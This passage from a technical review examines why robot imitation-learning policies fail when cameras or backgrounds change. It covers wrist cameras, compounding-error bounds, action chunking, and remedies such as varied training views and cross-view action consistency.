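Success rates rose in all 18 combinations of policy and task, by between 0.4 and 34.8 percentage points. The average still stayed below 45%, so missing camera information explains only some of the failures. Some of the others occur because the tasks themselves are hard. On the hardest task, fitting a square part onto a peg, Diffusion Policy succeeded about 2% of the time with or without the rays.

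The researchers repeated the comparison on a real arm with three tasks and 200 demonstrations of each. They couldn't easily move the heavy robot between recordings, so they covered the background with green cloth to remove the fixed reference points. The rays improved both ACT and Diffusion Policy on all three tasks, though each result comes from only 21 trials.

Several smaller experiments help explain when camera information is useful:

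- **More cameras:** Without the rays, a policy needed several times as many training cameras to reach the same success rate. With enough cameras the advantage became small, which suggests that policies can learn to work out the camera's position if the data are varied enough.
- **Relative movements:** Policies did best when they predicted a change in the hand's position and noticeably worse when they predicted its absolute position. This fits the example above, since the gap between hand and cup shows roughly which way to move, while an absolute position requires the full conversion.
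- **Random cropping:** Cutting a random window from each training image improved every task tested. Jiang and colleagues suggest that each crop acts like an extra camera.
- **A single summary:** Giving the network the extrinsics as one block of numbers for the whole image had no observable benefit.

The last result shows that a policy may fail to use the camera information it is given. Even with a summary of the camera's position, the network must calculate where each part of the image lies relative to the robot.

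### Which design choices help?

Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, argue that a policy needs the positions, relative to the robot, of the things in its images, and that the camera's location is useful only for working those out. To test this, they built a policy called VGP and replaced its parts one at a time.

VGP divides each image into small patches. A network normally labels each patch with its row and column, but the patch in row 5, column 7 shows a different point in space once the camera moves. VGP instead uses a depth image and the camera extrinsics to label each patch with the x, y and z coordinates of the point at its centre, measured from the robot's base. It labels the hand and the planned movements in the same coordinates, so the labelled distance from hand to handle is the same from every camera.

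In the main task, the robot had to open a simulated cabinet by a small knob, with two cameras looking over its shoulder and a third on its wrist. The cabinet scores are how far the robot opened the door, as a percentage of the angle the expert reached. The other columns give success rates on two of Jiang and colleagues' tasks.

| Version of the policy | Cabinet, fixed cameras | Cabinet, varied cameras | Can, varied cameras | Square part, varied cameras |
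|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGP | 69.1 | 64.4 | 96.7 | 29.3 |
| Row-and-column labels | 59.1 | 39.5 | 68.7 | 24.0 |
| Row-and-column labels and camera rays | 63.6 | 39.5 | 68.0 | 22.7 |
| Scene redrawn from standard viewpoints | 59.1 | 52.8 | 62.0 | 32.0 |
| Patches compressed by max pooling | 60.0 | 35.1 | 61.3 | 22.7 |
| Older image encoder, ResNet-18 | 67.2 | 60.9 | 84.7 | 26.0 |

When the cameras varied, VGP lost about 5 points on the cabinet, while the version with row-and-column labels lost about 20. Compressing all the patches into one short summary was just as harmful. Max pooling keeps only the strongest response to each feature and discards where it occurred, which does less harm when the camera never moves. Replacing the image encoder with an older one mattered much less. So the problem seems to lie more in how the policy tracks position than in how well it recognizes objects.

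In this study, adding camera rays did not improve the policy on any task when the cameras varied, whereas Jiang and colleagues found gains on every task. One possible reason is that Nakura and colleagues gave all their policies the position of the hand. If the hand is also visible in an image, the policy can compare the two and work out where the camera is, so the rays may add little. The studies also used different networks and different ways of choosing which trained copies to score, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

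VGP also receives depth images, which the ray-based policy doesn't, so its advantage over that policy isn't evidence that its labels are a better way to use the same information. The version that redraws the scene from standard viewpoints is a fairer comparison, since it also uses depth and extrinsics. VGP clearly beat that version on the cabinet and the can, but not on the square part.

With cameras at angles outside the training range, VGP's cabinet score fell from 64.4 to 51.4 and the ray-based policy's fell from 39.5 to 29.8. Supplying the geometry reduces a policy's dependence on familiar viewpoints but does not remove it. A new viewpoint also shows and hides different parts of an object.

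VGP needs calibrated cameras and depth at all times. It tolerated errors of about 1 cm and 1° in the camera extrinsics but got worse as noise in the depth images grew. In a real-world test of opening microwaves with randomly placed cameras, VGP trained only in simulation did better than the ray-based and redrawn versions, with 30 trials per policy.

### What a wrist camera adds

A camera bolted to the robot's wrist moves with the hand, so its position relative to the gripper stays the same when someone moves the external camera. The conversion from image to action that the policy learned for the wrist camera therefore remains correct, which gives many policies a way to finish a task after the external camera has moved.

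Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus with and without a wrist camera, and Huang and colleagues did the same with Cosmos Policy.

| Policy | Standard LIBERO | External camera moved | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT with wrist camera | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 78.5 |
| Cosmos Policy with wrist camera | 98.5% | 79.5% | 19.0 |
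| Cosmos Policy without wrist camera | 93.2% | 26.0% | 67.2 |

The wrist camera made little difference on standard LIBERO but a very large difference after the external camera moved. With new backgrounds, it made almost no difference to OpenVLA-OFT's success. This supports the geometric explanation, because a new background leaves both cameras' conversions correct, while moving the external camera makes only that camera's conversion wrong.

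A wrist camera doesn't guarantee robustness, however, because a policy can still rely on the less reliable external view. π0 also takes images from more than one camera, but the copy that Fei and colleagues tested still failed most of the time after the external camera moved.

Both groups tested how much policies need the external camera by replacing its image with a black frame. Three models that Fei and colleagues tested this way still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. When all the images were black, success fell to almost zero.

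Huang and colleagues ran the test on the LIBERO-Plus tasks with a changed camera, using 1,200 trials per condition. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 80.5% of trials with both views, 66.6% with the external view blacked out and 0.2% with the wrist view blacked out. The policy could therefore achieve more than four-fifths of its camera-robustness score without any image from the external camera, the one being tested.

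In this experiment, success without an image proves that the policy can do without it, but failure is harder to interpret. The policy may have needed the information in the image, or the black frame may only have disrupted its behavior.

### Looks and geometry in the wrist view

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the dependence on the wrist view more carefully on seven LIBERO tasks in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*. They trained small diffusion policies with one external and one wrist camera, and varied the textures and lighting in the training images. Blacking out the wrist view lowered these policies' scores by 56.2 points, compared with 15.3 points for the external view.

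They also used a milder test than a black frame. During the trial, they shifted the target 10 cm in the wrist image only and left the physical target where it was, so the image looked normal but its geometry was wrong. The success rate fell by an average of 33.3 percentage points, but the effect varied widely between tasks. It dropped from 82.1% to 2.1% for putting two food containers in a basket, but stayed above 90% for moving a bowl from a stove to a plate.

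Jiang, Liu and colleagues measured how much their policies' internal features changed when only the textures and lighting changed, relative to how much they changed when the robot and objects moved. Training on varied images reduced this ratio from 0.216 to 0.036, so appearance had almost no effect on the features, but it did not reduce the policies' dependence on the wrist view. A policy can learn to ignore how a scene looks and still rely heavily on where things appear in the image. This could explain why the newer models in LIBERO-Plus lose so little performance with new backgrounds and so much with new viewpoints.

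Another comparison supports this. Training on images whose textures or colours differed between the two cameras did no measurable harm on average. But success fell by 3.3 points (90% interval 0.6 to 6.3) when the two cameras' training images implied that the target had shifted in different directions, compared with equally large shifts that were consistent across the cameras. The effect is small, and all of these results come from small networks in simulation, so they may not carry over to large VLAs.

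### Why an unmoved wrist camera flatters the score

When a policy has a wrist camera, its LIBERO-Plus camera score reflects both how well it copes with a new external viewpoint and how well it manages without the external view. The score therefore doesn't reliably show whether the policy has learned to deal with new viewpoints. It is still a reasonable guide to what happens if someone knocks the external camera's tripod, because the wrist camera would be unaffected in that case too.

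*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) calls the wrist camera an "unperturbed visual shortcut" and therefore blacks it out during both training and testing. The wrist view does show the target, so relying on it isn't a mistake in the way that relying on a wall is, but it makes the result hard to interpret.

The wrist camera also has its own fixed conversion, which fails when the camera's mount changes. In *WARP-VLA*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) moved the wrist camera a few centimetres on LIBERO, also tilting it in half of the positions, and left the external camera in place. Each result below for a moved camera comes from 560 trials.

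| Change to the wrist camera | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| 2 cm, tilt of 0° or 3° | 90.5% | 86.1% |
| 4 cm, tilt of 0° or 6° | 20.9% | 26.1% |
| 6 cm, tilt of 0° or 9° | 6.1% | 11.8% |

On the LIBERO-Plus camera tasks, where only the external camera moves, π0.5 still succeeded about three-quarters of the time. Shifting the wrist camera by 4 cm harmed a policy of the same design far more.

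The size of the gripper may explain the sudden drop between 2 and 4 cm. Suppose a policy has learned to bring the object to a certain place in the wrist image and then close the fingers. If the camera is then moved 4 cm sideways, the hand stops 4 cm to one side of the object. Fingers that open 8 cm leave 2 cm on each side of an object 4 cm wide, so the grasp might just succeed with a 2 cm error but would fail with a 4 cm error.

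Lee and colleagues printed nine altered camera mounts for a real arm and saw the same kind of miss. π0.5 succeeded in 78% of trials with the original mount and an average of 36.7% with the altered ones. In the failures they describe, the hand approached the right object but did not centre it between the fingers. They suggest that the policy lined the object up with the camera as it had in training, without allowing for the new distance between camera and gripper.

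## How does a small error in perception become a failed task?

An error in perception can spoil a task directly, as when a moved camera makes the hand close 4 cm to one side of an object. A smaller error can also do harm gradually, by taking the robot into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where the policy makes new errors and drifts further from what they show. Researchers call this compounding error.

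### What one mistake can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that compounding can make the cost of cloning grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. On the states that the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with average probability ε (epsilon). If J is the expected total cost, π the policy and π* the expert, then

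J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states the expert would. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After a mistake, the robot may be in a state the demonstrations don't cover, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. Since at most T steps can go wrong, the expected number of mistakes is at most T times Tε, or T²ε.

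For T = 500 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 500² × 0.001 = 250, or half the maximum cost. If mistakes are independent and the policy never recovers from one, the expected cost is about 107 steps, because the policy has a 61% chance of making no mistake and its first mistake may come late. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected cost would be half a step.

The harm from a mistake thus depends mainly on whether the robot can recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a bound of uTε for tasks in which an expert who took over after a mistake could limit the added loss to u. With u = 10, the bound falls from 250 to 5. But in this bound, ε is the error rate on the states the policy itself reaches. Cloning doesn't measure that rate, whereas DAgger, the method they propose, collects the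 expert's corrections on those states.

A new wall or camera position raises ε. The value of 0.001 applies to the original images, and the policy may make far more mistakes on the same states when they look different. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, since the total loss over T steps can't exceed T. In the example, doubling ε to 0.002 is enough to raise the bound to 500, where it guarantees nothing.

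### A constant error in reaching and balancing

The errors after a visual change also tend to be in the same direction. After the 5° camera turn in the earlier example, the policy misjudges the cup's position by about 9 cm in the same direction in every image. Averaging over many images would reduce independent errors but not this one.

Suppose a hand is x cm from an object along a line, and the policy receives x + δ instead, where δ (delta) is a constant error. At each step, the policy moves the hand by half the distance it receives, so the next position is

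x′ = x − 0.5(x + δ)

If δ = 2 cm and the hand starts at 10 cm, it moves to 4, 1, −0.5, −1.25 and −1.6 cm, and settles at −2 cm, where the policy receives a distance of zero and stops. In general the hand settles at −δ, so the grasp fails only if δ exceeds the gripper's tolerance. This fits the sudden drop in success that Lee and colleagues found when they moved a wrist camera by 4 cm instead of 2 cm.

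Errors would do less harm if they were independent from one step to the next. If δ were drawn at random at each step, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 cm, the hand's final position would vary around the object with a standard deviation of about 1.2 cm.

Balancing is harder because a deviation grows unless something corrects it. Let x be how far a pole leans from upright, and suppose the lean grows by 20% per step without a correction:

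x′ = 1.2x − 0.7(x + δ)

The lean now settles at −1.4δ, where the policy receives −0.4δ and its correction of 0.28δ exactly cancels the growth of the lean. The instability has enlarged the error by 40%, but the pole stays up. A weaker correction would enlarge the error more. With a correction factor of 0.3 instead of 0.7, the lean would settle at −3δ.

Both examples assume that the policy corrects equally well everywhere. A cloned policy has learned its corrections only for deviations that the demonstrations contain. Suppose those cover leans of up to 2 cm, and the correction vanishes beyond that. The rule then becomes

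x′ = 1.2x

and the lean grows about sixfold in ten steps, since 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2.

A slightly larger perception error can now change the outcome. With δ = 1.4 cm, the lean settles at 1.96 cm, just inside the demonstrated range. With δ = 1.5 cm, it would settle at 2.1 cm, but it leaves the range on the fifth step and reaches about 12.6 cm ten steps later. In the reaching task, by contrast, the hand would stop where it was if the correction vanished.

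Some tasks fail even when the error does not compound. A hand that settles 4 cm from an object misses it, although its deviation never grew. More demonstrations of how to recover from drift would not help, because the policy receives an estimated distance of zero.

The examples also suggest why inaccurate readings of the body might hurt some tasks in DMC-VB more than others. A walking humanoid falls over without constant correction, so its task is closer to balancing than to reaching. The humanoid would also benefit more from medium data if, as Ortiz and colleagues expect, those data cover a wider range of positions.

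### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Ross and Bagnell's bound counts any difference from the expert's action as a mistake. That suits a game with a few buttons, but a robot's movements are continuous. If the expert moves 2 cm and the policy moves 1.99 cm, that counts as a mistake, so even an excellent policy can have an ε close to 1, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's. They proved that errors can compound much faster than quadratically with the number of steps, T, even in systems where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself. For some such systems, the error of any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations grows at least in proportion to 1.05ᵀ, which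 is a factor of about 130 over 100 steps. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

They illustrate the difficulty with a simplified system in one dimension. Suppose a deviation either keeps its direction or flips to the other side at each step, while growing by 20%:

x′ = 1.2x + a  or  x′ = −1.2x + a

If the expert always keeps x at zero, the demonstrations don't show which rule is true. A policy that takes the action a = −0.7x, as in the balancing example, halves the deviation under the first rule. Under the second, it multiplies the deviation by −1.9, so the system swings from side to side ever more widely. No other multiple of x shrinks the deviation under both rules.

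This simplified system is unstable without a policy. The full proof uses two systems that are each stable without a policy, but each expert's policy would destabilize the other expert's system. The result covers every method that learns only from the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning. If the system may be unstable without a policy, the worst-case growth is 2ᵀ, and Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no kind of policy can avoid it.

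In a simulation of a system built for the proof, a cloned policy's validation loss fell during training while its performance got worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system settles by itself. Diffusion policies did better than plain cloning, and executing several actions at a time improved them further.

These are worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues also describe conditions that limit how much errors compound. If the learned policy and the system are stable together, the policy's error when it runs is at most a fixed multiple of its error on the demonstrations. For the reaching task above, their formula gives a multiple of 5, however long the task lasts. Plain cloning also avoids exponential growth in error if the expert can stabilize the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path.

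The theory assumes that the policy receives the exact state, so the policy's initial error comes from imperfect learning. A visual change would add a perception error, which the validation loss doesn't include because it is computed on the original images.

### How quickly errors grow in manipulation

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured how an error grows in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. He added a small error to one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and compared the result with an undisturbed run. The added error was usually about as large as the policy's typical error on held-out demonstrations.

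Over 24 steps, the deviation clearly grew, by a factor of at least two, in 3% to 31% of the states, depending on the task and where the states came from. It clearly shrank in at most 5.5%, and in most states it did neither. Over the first eight steps, it clearly grew in 40% to 85% of the states. The deviation therefore grew mostly in the early steps and then levelled off.

On every task, the median growth in error over 24 steps was less than twofold. At 20% per step, as in the balancing example, the error would have grown about 80-fold. Errors evidently grow much more slowly in typical manipulation than in balancing without a correction, although a single error can still make the robot miss a small target.

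Goyal also let the policies choose a new action at every step after the disturbance. This often kept the deviation from clearly growing but rarely made it shrink, so the policies had not reliably learned to correct their own errors. He tested single disturbances with unchanged images, whereas a moved camera would add a new error at every step.

### Action chunks and delayed policies

If errors compound each time a policy acts on a new observation, acting on fewer observations might help. Many robot policies already do this by predicting a sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and executing it before using another image.

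On two OCBench tasks, Park and Levine found that policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that executed chunks of 25 actions, or half a second of movement, did much better. The policies trained on a constant stream of new demonstrations, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure.

Compounding is only one possible explanation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) tests delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an older image. If action chunking helps only by reducing the number of decisions, a delayed policy should gain nothing, because it makes as many decisions as an ordinary one.

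The table gives some of their success rates for diffusion policies trained on images and human demonstrations. The chunk lengths and fixed delays shown are the best of those tried. In the last column, the delay varied at random.

| Task | One action at a time | Action chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90, average of 90 tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Putting a can in a bin | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
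| Assembling a frame and hanging a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On LIBERO-90, the delayed policies beat the chunked ones, so making fewer decisions cannot be the main reason for the gain there. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that an older image helps because the robot had drifted less when the camera took it. They also prove that, for smooth and predictable systems, delays and chunks lower the worst-case bound on compounding errors by the same amount.

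Older images also help with behaviour that depends on the past. A person opening a drawer may pause at the handle for several steps before pulling. The images during the pause look nearly the same, so a policy given only the current image can't tell when to pull. An image from before the pause shows how long ago the hand arrived.

In the tool task, a fixed delay was not enough, but random delays recovered most of the difference. Lazzati and colleagues argue that a policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from images of many ages, and that using all these predictions works like combining several policies.

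Park and Levine tried random delays of zero to nine steps on one OCBench task. These policies did well, though not as well as policies that predict chunks of actions. Park and Levine also had the scripted demonstrator make a new random plan at every step, so its actions no longer depended on past ones. This narrowed the gap between single actions and chunks but didn't close it. They conclude that compounding errors and dependence on the past may both contribute to the gap.

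None of these experiments changed the wall or the camera. Chunks and delays would probably do little to correct a constant perception error, because the policy misplaces the cup by the same 9 cm whether the image from the turned camera is old or new. In the reaching example, a chunk planned from a biased image would still take the hand to −δ.

### Separating perception error from compounding

The closest test of a constant perception error is in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026). Malili trained policies on two simulated tasks, giving them numerical object positions with added random noise instead of images. The policies learned to rely less on the noisy object position and more on the position of the robot's arm. This works on the demonstrations because people steer the arm towards the object, so the arm's position partly shows where the object is.

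He then shifted the can's reported position by 10 mm for a whole episode. For diffusion policies trained with 12 mm of noise to pick up the can, the shift changed a single prediction only 25% as much as it did for policies trained without noise. But by the time the gripper closed, the hand's aim had moved 85% as much. The arm had been following the shifted position from the start, so its position no longer provided independent evidence of where the can was.

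Of the 15 policies that could be compared in this way, eight followed the shift almost fully and seven partly. All 15 followed it more than their single predictions implied. Similarly, if the policy in the reaching example moved the hand by 10% of the reported distance instead of 50%, each step would respond less to δ, but the hand would still settle at −δ. A constant error can therefore build up to its full effect without driving the robot into unfamiliar states.

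A literature search found no study that measures how errors compound over successive actions separately from perception error under a visual change, though one may exist. The off-centre grasps that Lee and colleagues describe on a real arm look like direct misses. A success rate alone doesn't show whether a task failed because of a direct miss or a gradual drift.

An experiment could separate perception error from drift by showing the policy the demonstrated states with a new wall or camera position and comparing its actions with the recorded ones. This would measure the perception error before any drift. The researchers would then let the policy control the robot under the same visual change and compare its actions with what the demonstrator would do in the states it reached. If the error were much larger in those states, drift would be the likely reason. Park and Levine made the second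 comparison in OCBench with policies that received the true state, but the benchmark can also render images from several cameras.

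## Which remedies work, and what do they reveal about the cause?

Remedies can help test why these policies fail. If a policy fails because its demonstrations showed only one wall or camera position, more varied recordings should prevent the failure. If it fails because the wall or viewpoint was correlated with the action, extra recordings should help only when they remove that correlation. If moving the camera makes the learned mapping from images to movements wrong, restoring the original view should restore success without further training.

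### More places or more recordings?

In the linear example with a fixed brightness, a million more demonstrations at the same brightness would have changed nothing. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes a similar test on real robots. People used a hand-held gripper with a camera to record two tasks, pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places. The researchers trained diffusion policies on different shares of the data and tested them in eight new places.

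The policies improved when the demonstrations came from more places, even if the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. More demonstrations per place helped at first, but using all of them was hardly better than using half. Performance roughly followed a power law in the number of places, so each doubling had about the same proportional effect. For two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train policies that succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

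The linear example predicts this result, and Factor World's policies also improved with more training environments. But the places differed in lighting and clutter as well as background, so background alone may not explain the gain. The result is also weak evidence about cameras, because a camera fixed to the gripper always sees the fingers from the same position.

Recordings from varied external cameras are less common, because most laboratories mount their cameras in one place. *DROID* (2024), a large robot dataset, covers 564 scenes and 1,417 camera viewpoints. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) takes extra viewpoints from the wrist camera, which films the scene from a new position whenever the hand moves.

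Varying the viewpoint could create a shortcut if every demonstration has its own camera position, because the viewpoint then identifies the arrangement of the objects. Jiang and colleagues filmed each demonstration with three cameras and moved one of them before the next, so that successive demonstrations showed different arrangements from two shared viewpoints.

### Retraining on changed cameras and backgrounds

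Fei and colleagues tested varied training data directly on LIBERO-Plus. They replayed LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes and kept the successful runs, which gave them more than 20,000 demonstrations with new cameras, backgrounds, lighting, image noise, instructions or extra objects. They then fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on these data and tested it on the filtered tasks.

| Change in the test | Before retraining | After retraining | Gain (points) |
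|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% | 37.2 |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 2.9 |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 8.6 |

The new data did not vary the robot's starting pose, so the 8.6-point gain on tests with new starting poses roughly shows how much the extra training helped in general. The gain with new cameras was more than four times as large, which is good evidence that the lack of camera variety had caused much of the failure. The result for backgrounds is less informative because the policy had little room to improve. OpenVLA or WorldVLA, which failed badly with new backgrounds, would have been a better test.

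Fei and colleagues placed the cameras for the new training data only 5° from the test cameras, on a sphere around the scene. They used different textures for training and testing, but applied them to the same kinds of surface. The experiment therefore shows that retraining works within a familiar range of viewpoints, but not whether it works beyond that range.

The retrained policy also had a wrist camera, so it might have learned to rely more on that view. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because training on recordings with changed cameras also helped in a test without wrist images. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* blacked out the wrist view and fine-tuned π0.5 either on standard LIBERO or on LIBERO-Plus's public set of these varied recordings. Success on the LIBERO-Plus camera tasks was 16.8% with the standard recordings and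 74.7% with the varied ones. With the usual camera, however, success was lower with the varied recordings (78.7%) than with the standard ones (91.1%).

The spacing of the training cameras also matters. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* reports an experiment with π0 on six RLBench tasks, using cameras at regular angles around the robot and no wrist camera. At new angles between the training cameras, π0 succeeded 33.2% of the time when those cameras were 15° apart, 25.5% at 30° and 16.8% at 45°.

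With training cameras 15° apart, the policy trained on many views succeeded almost as often at new angles (33.2% on average) as at the better of the two neighbouring training angles (36.5%). But even at its best training angle, it succeeded only 42.0% of the time. A policy trained from a single viewpoint succeeded 65.3% of the time from that viewpoint and 6.3% after the camera rotated by 15°. If the two experiments covered the same tasks, training on many views nearly closed the gap between training angles and new ones but made the tasks harder to learn, as the geometric explanation predicts.

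### Creating variation artificially

Making new images from old recordings takes less work than recording again. Random cropping is the simplest method, and Jiang and colleagues found that it helped on every task they tested. Other methods generate the scene from a new viewpoint or replace its background, while keeping the recorded action.

*View-Invariant Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Novel View Synthesis* (2024) describes VISTA, an algorithm that adds new viewpoints in this way. For each recorded image, it picks a random camera position, generates the view from there and pairs that view with the recorded action. It screens out poor images using a measure of visual similarity, then clones a policy from the enlarged dataset. The recorded action suits a generated image only if the objects appear in the right places. If an error in the image shifts the cup by 2 cm, the policy learns a reach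 that is 2 cm off.

*RoVi-Aug* (2024) also changes the robot's appearance, so that recordings from one kind of arm can help train another. It runs several models in sequence, and their errors can accumulate. For example, if one model mislabels an object as part of the robot, the next may produce a faulty scene. The method changes viewpoints but not backgrounds.

In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested training on extra viewpoints under nearly ideal conditions. They used LIBERO's simulator to render each demonstration from new camera positions, which avoids the errors of a generative model, and fine-tuned π0.5 on these views. They then moved the external camera by small, medium or large amounts, up to 15 cm and 60°, and left the wrist camera in place. The fine-tuned policy averaged 87.2% success, compared with 69.9% for ordinary π0.5. Most of the gain came from the large shifts,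 where success rose from 45.0% to 86.2%. With small shifts, success fell from 92.4% to 87.6%.

Although the new test viewpoints came from the same range as the training viewpoints, the improvement did not carry over from one task to others. When Heo and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on extra views of a single task, its success from new viewpoints fell on the other nine tasks in the set. If the policy had learned to work out the camera's position, it should have been able to do so on other tasks with the same robot and similar scenes. Forgetting may also have contributed, because success from the original viewpoint fell as fine-tuning went on, even when the data covered all ten tasks.

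The closest test for replaced backgrounds comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They altered clips from several robot datasets by changing the viewpoint, lighting, noise or background, using 859 textures for tables, floors and walls. They trained a VLA on the altered clips by ordinary cloning, then fine-tuned it on standard LIBERO using only the external camera.

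This policy succeeded 82.0% of the time on standard LIBERO, 50.5% with LIBERO-Plus's new backgrounds and 39.3% with its new camera viewpoints. Kim and colleagues do not report LIBERO-Plus scores for the same policy trained without the altered clips, so the size of any benefit is unknown, but the losses were still large. One possible reason is that the last stage of training used only the standard scenes, with a fixed camera and the usual background textures. Fei and colleagues instead varied the demonstrations of the tasks they tested.

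### Do better pretrained encoders help?

A large vision-language model is trained on images with many backgrounds and viewpoints before it learns to control a robot. If unfamiliar images were the main cause of failure, this pretraining should help.

The choice of image encoder makes some difference. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, fine-tuning DINOv2 worked better than fine-tuning CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, or an older network trained to classify images. The researchers attribute this to DINOv2's ability to represent the layout of a scene and the outlines of objects.

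But a good backbone, the pretrained model on which a VLA is built, does not guarantee robustness. Fei and colleagues tested several VLAs that use only the external camera. These are their scores on the filtered LIBERO-Plus tasks:

| Model | Pretrained backbone | New camera viewpoint | New background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | 0.8% | 34.8% |
| UniVLA | Prismatic-7B | 1.8% | 81.0% |
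| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | Prismatic-7B | 10.4% | 93.6% |
| NORA | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.2% | 58.6% |

With new backgrounds, the three models built on Prismatic-7B scored from 34.8% to 93.6%. Part of this range reflects differences in basic skill, since OpenVLA was also the weakest on standard LIBERO. NORA scored higher than OpenVLA in both tests with a backbone less than half the size. All four models did badly when the camera moved. How a model learns actions from its backbone's features therefore seems to matter at least as much as the backbone.

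The evidence from newer backbones is also limited. The version of ABot-M0 built on Qwen3.5-4B scored about 5 points higher with new cameras and 2 points higher with new backgrounds than the first release, but the training may have differed in other ways. None of these comparisons is between large and small versions of the same backbone trained on the same demonstrations, which would isolate the effect of size.

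An encoder trained on geometry might help more with camera changes. Heo and colleagues tested GeoAwareVLA, whose encoder, VGGT, extracts three-dimensional information from several images. It averaged 86.1% when they moved the external camera. On LIBERO-Long, the set with the longest tasks, it scored 82.9% with the external camera moved but only 5.2% with the wrist camera moved. Ordinary π0.5 scored 49.0% on the same set with the external camera moved and 28.6% with the wrist camera moved.

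Heo and colleagues suggest that GeoAwareVLA learned to use VGGT's description of the scene relative to the wrist camera. Moving the external camera would leave that description correct, while moving the wrist camera would shift everything in it. They did not test this suggestion directly, but it fits the geometric explanation. Even if an encoder represents space well, the policy can learn a conversion that works only for one mounting of the wrist camera.

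A policy can also ignore good features. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* reports exploratory runs in which π0.5 received extra features derived from VGGT that were meant to stay the same from every viewpoint. Success with changed cameras was 15.3%, no better than the 16.8% from ordinary fine-tuning. Supplying features from the wrong image, or the same features for every image, produced similar behaviour, so the policy evidently made little use of what the extra features contained.

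In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, researchers trained a small network to estimate the camera's rotation relative to the robot from a VLA's features. When this training could also change the features, the average error was 1.4° with features from the image encoder and 3.7° with features from deeper in the vision-language model. When the features were kept fixed, the errors rose to 13.2° and 36.0°. Pretraining and learning to act had therefore not made the camera's direction easy to read from the features.

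### Training for the same action from every view

A more direct remedy is to penalize a policy for choosing different actions when it sees the same situation from different cameras. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* tests this remedy. The researchers reset the LIBERO simulator to 338,575 recorded moments and rendered each one from the usual camera position and from a different one. The robot and objects were in the same places in both images, so the recorded action was correct for both.

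Suppose the recorded movement is 2 cm. If the policy predicts 3 cm from one view and 1 cm from the other, its average squared error is 1. If it predicts 3 cm from both views, the error is again 1. Ordinary cloning treats the two cases as equally bad. The new term adds

λ · (prediction from the moved camera − prediction from the usual camera)²

and so raises the loss only when the predictions disagree. With the weight that the researchers chose, disagreement counts about 2.8 times as much as it does in ordinary cloning. The loss is then 2.8 in the first case and 1 in the second. For π0.5, the term compares flow-matching steps instead of finished actions.

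The table gives success rates for three kinds of camera change. All the policies had their wrist view blacked out, so these scores can't be compared with standard LIBERO-Plus results.

| Training of π0.5 | Moved back | Moved around the scene | Turned in place | All camera changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recordings | 1.1% | 13.2% | 45.7% | 16.8% |
| Paired views, ordinary cloning | 72.7% | 79.9% | 87.2% | 79.8% |
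| Paired views, with the new term | 81.9% | 87.9% | 90.6% | 87.2% |

When the policy was trained on standard recordings, moving the camera back did the most harm and turning it did the least, the same order that Huang and colleagues found for Cosmos Policy. Training on the paired views accounts for 63 of the 70 points gained. The extra term raised the success rate 7.4 points above that of ordinary cloning on the same images, and the gain appeared in all three training runs. Success from the usual camera did not fall.

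The researchers also applied the extra term to mismatched pairs, comparing the policy's prediction for one moment with its prediction for another. Success with changed cameras fell to 25.8%, which shows that not all pressure towards similar outputs helps. The comparison with ordinary cloning is better evidence that correct pairs help, because mismatched pairs push the policy towards the same action in every situation, which would harm almost any policy.

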